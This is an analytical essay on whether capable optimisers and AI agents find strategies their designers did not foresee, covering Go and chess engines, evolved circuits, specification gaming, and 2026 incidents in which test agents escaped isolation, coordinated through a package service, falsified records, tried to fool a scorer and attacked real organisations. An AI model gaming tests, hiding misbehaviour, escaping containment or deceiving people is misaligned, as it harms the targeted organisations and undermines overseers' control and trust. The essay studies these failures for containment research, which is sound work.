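The one-in-10,000 figure is AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a person was to play the move, based on what it had learned from thousands of expert games. It is not a count of how often people have played it. After 36 moves, the board had about 325 empty points, so someone placing a stone at random would have chosen that point about once in 325 tries. By AlphaGo's estimate, an expert was some 30 times less likely to choose it than someone playing at random. If the estimate is right, human training was steering players away from the move.

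AlphaGo played move 37 anyway because its search used each move's estimated value as well as the forecast. The search concentrated on moves with the highest *Q + u*, where *Q* is the move's estimated value and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*). *P* is the forecast probability of a human playing the move, and *N* is how often the search has already tried it. When *P* is one in ten thousand, the bonus is tiny, so Bailey infers in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high estimated value.

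Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying he thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities until one of its moves convinced him it was creative. Move 37 is an example of a strategy that people didn't foresee but could appreciate once they saw it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

We can't tell from one famous move whether people can learn to find such moves themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

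Much of what AlphaZero learned was already familiar. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could read many human chess concepts off its network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues wanted the remainder, and looked for it in four steps:

1. They picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably need something that the program learned late in training.
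2. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with ones that its search had rated as worse. They looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal activations *z* such that *v·z*(preferred) ≥ *v·z*(worse) at every step, keeping *v* as simple as possible. They call each such direction a concept.
3. They checked whether examples of the concept could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked it. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
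4. They threw out concepts that they could reconstruct from human games as well as from AlphaZero's games. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

They then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

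| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster put his bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players learn early not to trade a queen for so little, especially when the benefits come much later.

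The gains are encouraging, but Schut and colleagues call the study only a proof of concept. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small if it measures variation between concepts, because results this mixed would give a standard error of at least about 0.3.

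The study also had no control group of grandmasters. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, the concept puzzles worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they did not make this comparison with the grandmasters. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, but argue that players this good look for them anyway.

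The study is stronger evidence that people can learn to recognise AlphaZero's strategies than that they could not have invented them. The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "not natural", and they could follow the reasoning once they saw it. But they had solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, so they could find at least some of these moves on their own. For the rest, we know only that they didn't find them in the time they had. We also can't learn from this study whether AlphaZero has ideas that no human could learn, because Schut and colleagues kept only the ones that were easy to teach.

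### The weak player that beats KataGo

Lee Sedol won only the fourth of his five games against AlphaGo, after playing a move that many professionals called "divine". Although he was losing the match, he had exposed a weakness in the stronger program, which its developers later patched.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) produced a much more extreme case in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They knew it had to have weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach in a game with about 10^172 possible states, but they didn't know what the weaknesses were. To find them, they trained an attacker that played only against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies while planning moves.

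Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, which found a different one. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

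Letting KataGo search for longer didn't stop the attacker from winning most games. At 4,096 "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, but the attacker won 97% of games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker plays Go so badly that even amateurs beat it. Its strategy is simple enough for a person to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had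 exploited either weakness before.

Pelrine's wins against KataGo don't contradict Vinge's principle, because he can't predict its moves in general and only has to know one kind of position that it gets wrong. They are harder to reconcile with the other half of Vingean uncertainty, which is confidence about who will win. Anyone who knew KataGo's strength would have bet heavily on it against a program that loses to amateurs, and would have lost the bet nearly every time. An agent can be unpredictable without being especially intelligent, and one that plays far better than any human can still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid.

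KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The improved program beat the old attacker, but the attacker started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One trained the program for nine rounds against ever newer attackers. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The table gives the results of ring attacks that the researchers trained or adapted against each version.

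| Version of the program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, some training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

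The rows aren't a ranking, because the amount of search and the effort spent on each attack differ. The defences helped. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. However, none of the defences stopped the ring attack completely. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack that makes KataGo give away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

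The failure of the nine-round defence is the most instructive. The program learned to beat each attacker it had trained against, usually more than 95% of the time, and then lost to the next variation. To a human, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to stop. A list of forbidden actions has a similar problem, because it covers the actions on the list and misses similar ones. The comparison is limited, though, because the defender was a neural network learning from examples, whereas people who write rules can at least try to forbid the general type of attack.

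### How much a rook is worth

When chess players differ greatly in strength, the stronger one often starts with some pieces missing, which is called playing at "odds". The results give a rough idea of how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill, and so of whether people with extra material can hold off a smarter opponent whose moves they can't predict.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, reports trying this against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, had a rating of about 1100, which is typical of a casual player. Under the standard Elo formula, a player who is *D* points weaker has an expected score of

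1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

With equal material, titotal had an estimated 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 2,450 points. titotal thought the real chance was even lower, comparable to the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish.

An extra rook turned a practically hopeless contest into one that titotal, a casual player, could eventually win. With Stockfish starting a rook down, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. When Stockfish started without its queen, it could not reliably beat titotal, who could win fairly often. The 50 games at rook odds also gave titotal practice against the same opponent, which a person facing a dangerous agent might not get.

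These results may reflect how Stockfish works more than they reflect intelligence in general. Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply about as well as it would. When it is a rook down, every move loses against such an opponent, so it has little reason to prefer the messy positions where a human is likely to go wrong. titotal suggested that a human grandmaster might do better than the engine when giving odds, by setting traps that suit the opponent.

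Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, now has versions trained specifically to play with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match on 29 November 2025 between these versions and 19 strong human players, in which the engine usually started without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and there was prize money for wins and draws. According to Leela Chess Zero, the event suggests that a master with an extra rook is no longer guaranteed to beat a computer in a slow game, though for decades it had seemed obvious that the master would win.

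The amount of extra material needed to make up for a gap in skill is not fixed. A rook was enough for a casual player to beat Stockfish eventually, but it may not be enough for a master against an engine that accounts for human mistakes. A player with a big enough advantage doesn't have to predict the opponent's moves, and titotal would obviously beat a Stockfish that had only a king and three pawns. But it is hard to know how big an advantage is enough. The rules guarantee that a bishop never leaves its colour, whereas the claim that a master with an extra rook always beats the computer only summarised experience with the engines of the time. A guard who relied on that claim would have been relying on a limit that better engines could remove.

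### What the board leaves out

Move 37, AlphaZero's queen sacrifice and the ring attack all work through rules that a beginner can learn in an afternoon. They are good evidence that search finds strategies people miss. But because these games contain no causes that people don't know about, the examples are no evidence that a smarter agent would find such causes.

The rules also exclude bribery and anything else a player could do outside the game. Experimenters can relax that restriction, and some language models have tampered with their chess games when they had access to the computer running the games.

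Other differences make games too favourable to the smarter player. AlphaZero could compute exactly what position would follow from any move, so it could practise against itself as often as its computers allowed, and its mistakes did no harm. An agent in the physical world often has to guess what its actions will do, and it may not get a second attempt. Some plans that seemed excellent to it would fail because it had a detail wrong.

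No one can convert the chess odds into odds for a real conflict, because there is no agreed way to say whether humanity's advantages over an AI would amount to a pawn or a queen. The attacks on KataGo may apply better outside games. Tseng and colleagues argue that if nobody can make a superhuman program reliable in a game as self-contained as Go, doing so in open-ended settings will probably be harder.

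## Experiments in which optimisers used what their designers had left out

An optimiser is a procedure that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. It can use anything that affects the score, including things its designers didn't think of. This makes little difference in pure chess, because the rules list everything that matters. In the experiments below, the search had access to a wider domain than the designers had in mind. These experiments test the premise that an agent searching hard will use options nobody thought of, if such options exist and work.

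### A circuit that told two tones apart

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, let a computer design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The chip was a grid of small cells that could each perform a simple logical operation on signals from their four neighbours. The computer could rewire the grid by changing bits in the chip's memory. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner of the 64 × 64 grid, so 1,800 bits described a whole design (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

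The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer with a clock would find this trivial, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

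Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

1. The computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing a circuit.
2. It loaded each circuit onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. The score depended on how much the average voltage differed between the two tones.
3. It copied the best circuit unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by mixing and randomly altering earlier circuits, choosing high scorers more often as parents.
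4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

The best of the original 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path that led to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a path. Next, a program picked cells at random and held their outputs at a constant value, keeping each one fixed if the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, some of which had no connected path to the output. Fixing the output of one of these unconnected cells badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though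 no other cell used that output. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The chip's makers intended each cell to act as a logic gate, which is either on or off. But a gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies a signal, and it can do many other things when wired in ways that digital engineers avoid. Thompson points out that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for how all the pieces of metal, oxide and silicon interact. Engineers therefore restrict how the parts interact until they can understand the whole. The algorithm could work without those equations because it could try each circuit and measure the result.

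The experiment was meant to let the search use the chip's physics freely, so it is a weaker example of a designer caught unawares than it sounds. The narrow domain was the one the chip's makers had in mind. Connections inside the chip run only one way, so no design could damage it by joining two outputs together. Thompson relied on this limit to run about 250,000 trials without checking any of the designs beforehand. This is a small example of people safely running something they can't predict, because they know one thing it can't do.

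The circuit was also fragile, because it depended on unnoticed details that could change. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range of laboratory temperatures during the experiment, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened all the windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best design to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

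### The oscillator that worked as a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a later experiment at Sussex that produced something nobody had asked for. Paul Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He wanted it to run at 25,000 cycles per second, using ten transistors and a board of programmable switches but none of the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing.

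Oscillation almost never arises by chance in a random network of transistors, and early runs that rewarded nothing else got nowhere. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise. For any circuit whose output was above 60 cycles per second, the score was

*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|),

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency and *k* a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady output, and the last bracket rewards a frequency near the target. Slower circuits scored only *a*. The equipment took 20 samples from each circuit over two thousandths of a second.

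Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but Layzell examined them and found that they didn't oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with copper tracks on the circuit board serving as the aerial, so in a modest sense they were radio receivers. They scored well because the scoring method gave credit for any strong signal that stayed steady during the short test, wherever it came from.

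Other circuits depended on the laboratory in other ways. Some worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that was measuring them, because they used it as a path to ground. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron, which nobody would have listed among the parts available to the circuits.

Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe machine, which turns its transistors into a wireless transmitter and gets onto the Internet, is probably based partly on Layzell's experiment. He gives no source for it, but the reminders at the end of his unfinished definition of richness include an old example of an evolutionary algorithm that built a radio from transistors to make a clock circuit. Clock circuits use oscillators to keep time, so the example fits Layzell's experiment and not Thompson's, which involved no radio or clock.

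The real circuits did far less than the imaginary machine. They picked up a signal, and Bird and Layzell don't report that any of them sent one. The search could also reach this result gradually, because each small increase in the strength of the output raised the score. Joining a wireless network offers no such gradual path, because a connection that half works is usually useless. An agent that could plan ahead might still manage to join one, but the experiment isn't evidence that it could.

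Bird and Layzell argue instead that a new kind of sensor can't realistically evolve inside a simulation, because the programmer has to specify in advance how the surroundings affect each part. Real transistors respond to radio waves whether or not anyone has thought about that. If Bird and Layzell are right, a simulated world is a narrower domain than a laboratory bench, though it still includes any mistakes its programmers made.

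### Faulty measures, bugs and new solutions

Those mistakes turn out to matter a great deal. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected stories from researchers who had watched evolutionary algorithms do unexpected things. Some came from faulty measures, where the score didn't capture what the researchers wanted. Others came from bugs in the software, and others were legitimate solutions that the researchers hadn't considered or had thought impossible. (The collection also has a group of stories about simulated organisms that came to resemble real ones.)

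| What researchers wanted | What the search produced | Why it was unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that move quickly over the ground | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over | Faulty measure: it rewarded average speed |
| A repaired program that sorts numbers | A program that always returned an empty list | Faulty measure: an empty list is never out of order |
| Smooth braking for aircraft landing on a ship | A force so enormous that the simulator recorded it as zero | Bug in the simulator |
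| A program that plays the Atari game *Q\*bert* well | Moves that made the score climb to nearly a million | Bug in the game |
| The fastest walk for a six-legged robot without its feet touching the ground | A robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows | New solution |
| A simulated organism that follows a trail but can't sense where it ends | An organism that counted its steps and stopped at the end | New solution |

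Lehman and colleagues put Thompson's circuit among the valid solutions. Layzell's radio isn't in their collection, but it would fit two of its categories, because the score was faulty and picking up radio waves with a circuit board was also a new and real way to get a signal.

Better measures and more careful programming would have prevented the falling creatures and the enormous braking force, but they wouldn't have stopped the robot from walking on its elbows. In that case the researchers had assumed that a robot can't walk without using its feet, and neither the measure nor the program was faulty. Lehman and colleagues think that faulty measures are probably the most common source of surprise, so people can fix the cause of many surprises.

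Designers often needed several attempts to fix such flaws. To get creatures that jumped, Peter Krcah first rewarded the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures became tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures grew a long pole and toppled over, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. In another project, physicists wanted arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

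This looks very much like Yudkowsky's "nearest unblocked strategy". But Lehman and colleagues also describe many cases in which the repairs worked. The falling creatures learned to move in other ways once their designer removed the advantage of starting tall. People found the loopholes one at a time, which was acceptable because a failed run wasted little more than computer time.

One entry describes a 1997 university competition in which programs played a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program evolved to place a mark extremely far away. Its opponents tried to expand their record of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The move was legal, and it won because the opponents ran on computers with limited memory, which the rules of tic-tac-toe don't cover.

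### Language models that game their tests

Researchers now find similar behaviour in language models. They usually call it specification gaming or reward hacking, which means meeting the literal measure of a task in a way its designers did not intend. Unlike evolutionary algorithms, language models can read their instructions and often have the information to tell what the user wanted.

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some reasoning models tampered with a chess game when they were outmatched. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), chat models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't do this without explicit nudging. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that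 the experiment measures specification gaming reasonably well, but is more cautious about how fully it covers that behaviour and whether the result applies elsewhere. A single artificial chess task can't show how often models would cheat in ordinary work.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents a broader set of eight tests, five of which don't involve writing code. In one, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging a sale that doesn't count. In another, it has to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and it can either report the problem or make up an answer. Every model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least.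 These are no longer the newest models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

These experiments provide good evidence that models will exploit a loophole, but less evidence that people can't foresee it, because the researchers put it there. They knew exactly which action would count as gaming before they ran the test, and they made it easy so that weaker models could do it too. Logging a false sale therefore shows that a model is untrustworthy without showing that it is uncontainable.

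METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. While trying to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallowed as cheating. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

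| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, so it doesn't solve the problem. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks.

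In METR's test, as in Layzell's experiment, a score meant to measure one ability also rewarded something else, and the people running the test had to inspect the results to find out. The harm in METR's case was an unusable score, though AI agents have since affected real organisations too. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

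### How often it happens

People know about many of these cases partly because they are memorable. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a collection of "greatest hits". Nobody counted the experiments in which the algorithm did roughly what its designers expected, so the collection shows that surprises happen in many kinds of experiment, but not how likely a surprise is in a new one. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of practitioners as a next step.

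Tests of language models have measured how often they reward hack, and the rates vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* cites earlier work by METR that found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% on a set of research engineering tasks. It also cites a benchmark of 13 models on which the rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Making the test environment harder to exploit cut the exploits on that benchmark by 87.7%. The review of loss-of-control evidence describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks increasingly easy to game. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate the behaviour.

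There is no single base rate, because how often a model games a task depends on the model, the wording of the instructions and the number of loopholes. None of these figures measures how often designers fail to foresee a strategy, which is what matters for uncontainability. A high rate of gaming could come from one well-known trick, and a very low rate could still include tricks that nobody had imagined.

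### Whether surprise grows with intelligence

Yampolskiy suggested that surprise grows roughly in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The early experiments fit this badly. Thompson's algorithm was less intelligent, on any ordinary scale, than the people it surprised. It copied strings of bits, mixed them and changed a few at random, with no representation of a circuit, a tone or a transistor, yet it produced a circuit that many people thought couldn't exist.

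These algorithms surprised people because they tried whatever came up and kept whatever scored well, while an engineer starts with designs she can understand. This supports Yudkowsky's remark that most such anecdotes can be explained without superior intelligence. But it also means that the anecdotes can't show that superior intelligence would produce more surprises. At most they show that unforeseen options are common enough for a crude search to find some of them. A better search would presumably find more, provided it still maximised the same score.

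Studies of language models give mixed evidence on this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it with further training in reasoning. The further training increased the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was about 300% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Much of the training used coding and mathematics problems, so the models may have learned to game tasks as well as to reason. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but three of the differences were within the margin of error.

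In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend across models. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the hidden tests that checked whether the features worked together. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

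But a gap can appear without any gaming. A weak programmer may honestly build each feature and fail to make them work together, and the measure would count this as reward hacking. Some of the failures were clearly shortcuts, including a "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, but the measure can't distinguish those from ordinary incompetence, which should be less common in stronger models. The gaps also tended to be larger for bigger programs. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. More complicated work gives an agent more ways to pass the tests without doing the job, and makes it harder for people to read everything it wrote.

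Researchers could also usually understand a surprising result once they watched a video or read the code, and Lehman and colleagues warn that this makes the surprises look more predictable than they were. The clearest exceptions are hardware circuits. Bird and Layzell found it difficult to work out exactly how their successful oscillators functioned, and a simulation didn't oscillate even though it included all the stray electrical effects they expected. They could say only that Thompson's circuit kept time through some subtle property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance. These circuits come closest to strategies that people wouldn't recognise as working even if they saw them, although the circuits relied on ordinary electricity, not unknown physics.

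Explaining a strategy afterwards helps people prepare for the next one, but it doesn't make the agent containable. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, though new simulations still surprise them.

That kind of learning depends on people noticing the behaviour, and an optimiser can come to hide it without being clever. Charles Ofria, a researcher at Michigan State University, wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. His system tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway. The test's inputs were always the same, and the organisms had evolved not to reproduce when they received them. When he made the inputs random, the organisms evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so some slipped through.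 He finally stopped it by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent.

METR has a similar worry about language models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly reassuring because it was so easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating would therefore be hard to interpret, since it could mean either that the model cheated less or that it hid its cheating better.

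## Unforeseen actions and results of AI systems at work

In 2026, AI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked organisations unconnected to the tests. The people running the tests hadn't expected this, but that alone doesn't make the agents uncontainable. Operators can fail to foresee a strategy because nobody knew it existed, but they can also leave a well-known strategy off their list of things to prevent, or make a setup mistake that gives the agent options they thought it lacked.

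### The incidents of July 2026

The largest attack involved agents at OpenAI. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

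OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave seven models a hacking challenge and ran it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

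### Which strategies were new

Each incident had several causes, so the table sorts the parts separately.

| Incident | New to experts | Known but unlisted | Mistake in the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Undiscovered flaws in OpenAI's package service | Agents leaving messages for one another, which they had done since May | Some tasks were impossible |
| Anthropic's agents and the organisations they broke into | Nothing reported | Carrying on despite signs that the target was real | An Internet connection that should have been closed |
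| AISI's 122 runs | Nothing in the methods | Deceiving real people | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |

OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the Internet while letting them install software through an internal package service. The agents got out by using flaws in that service. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes these flaws as previously unknown. They are the clearest example in any of the incidents of something nobody had listed in advance. But people could understand them. OpenAI's staff investigated an earlier break-in on 5 July and the company reported the flaw behind it to the service's developer the next day. The agents were uncontainable in the ordinary sense, but nothing here suggests the strong form.

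The agents' message-passing was much less of a surprise by July, because OpenAI had already had several chances to notice it:

- On 12 and 13 May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the package service.
- By 26 May, some agents had used the service to reach the Internet. Around then, an internal team saw both the notes and some forbidden Internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
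- On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service and shut it down. It blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents found another way to leave notes. By the end of the next day, they had also found another way onto the Internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders hadn't understood what the message board meant. So in early July, some OpenAI staff knew about the strategy, but the people who needed to know didn't account for it in their plans. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on who is watching it, and the many people watching within a large company know different things.

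The events after 5 July look like a real case of Yudkowsky's "nearest unblocked strategy". OpenAI blocked particular routes, and the agents found others within two days of the restart. OpenAI later removed the package service from that environment completely, which closed every route through the service, including any undiscovered ones.

### What the agents wanted

METR and OpenAI give different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the answers to the test. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the answers in the intended way, and they spent most of their effort learning how to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

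This would have made the attack hard to predict even for someone who knew that the agents wanted a high score, because she would also have needed to know that they were wrong about how to get one. Vingean uncertainty assumes that people can predict a capable agent's results from its goal, but here the agents pursued an obvious goal by attacking a company for no good reason.

Cotra, one of the METR investigators, lists what she got wrong in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She expected that a few agents had broken out separately, and thought reports of agents leaving notes were garbled. She also hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or to put so much work into falsifying their records. She is an expert on AI risk and already knew that an attack had taken place, so her mistakes are good evidence that what the agents did was hard to imagine.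 But she was surprised mainly by the scale of the cooperation and how far the agents would go, and she could understand all of it once she read the transcripts.

One of her readers said the attack wasn't surprising, and another asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on a machine with no Internet connection at all. The second reader has a point, because a working block on Internet access wouldn't have required anyone to imagine 700 cooperating agents.

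OpenAI calls the attack the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", one of which was that the test contained impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. People hadn't foreseen the behaviour, but OpenAI's training records already contained some of the evidence they needed. When OpenAI reviewed the records afterwards, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model involved.

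### An open connection and a missing instruction

Anthropic's incidents began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests, which left an Internet connection open even though the instructions said Claude had no Internet access. Anthropic says the models used basic techniques and no complex vulnerabilities. Anyone who knew about the connection could have predicted that an agent ordered to break into a computer might break into a real one.

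In July, Anthropic therefore called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it thought this judgment had been too generous. In the worst case, a model named Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection that let the model reach real systems doesn't explain why it carried on.

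Anthropic already knew of the general problem, having seen milder versions of this recklessness in earlier models. It says that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents, but that they are not a new kind of failure. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and had no solution within the rules.

AISI deliberately gave the agents Internet access so they could download tools. Deceiving people into accepting malicious code is an old trick, and AISI could easily have forbidden it, but didn't because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. A mistake in some of the prompts made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI says that their actions "were to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

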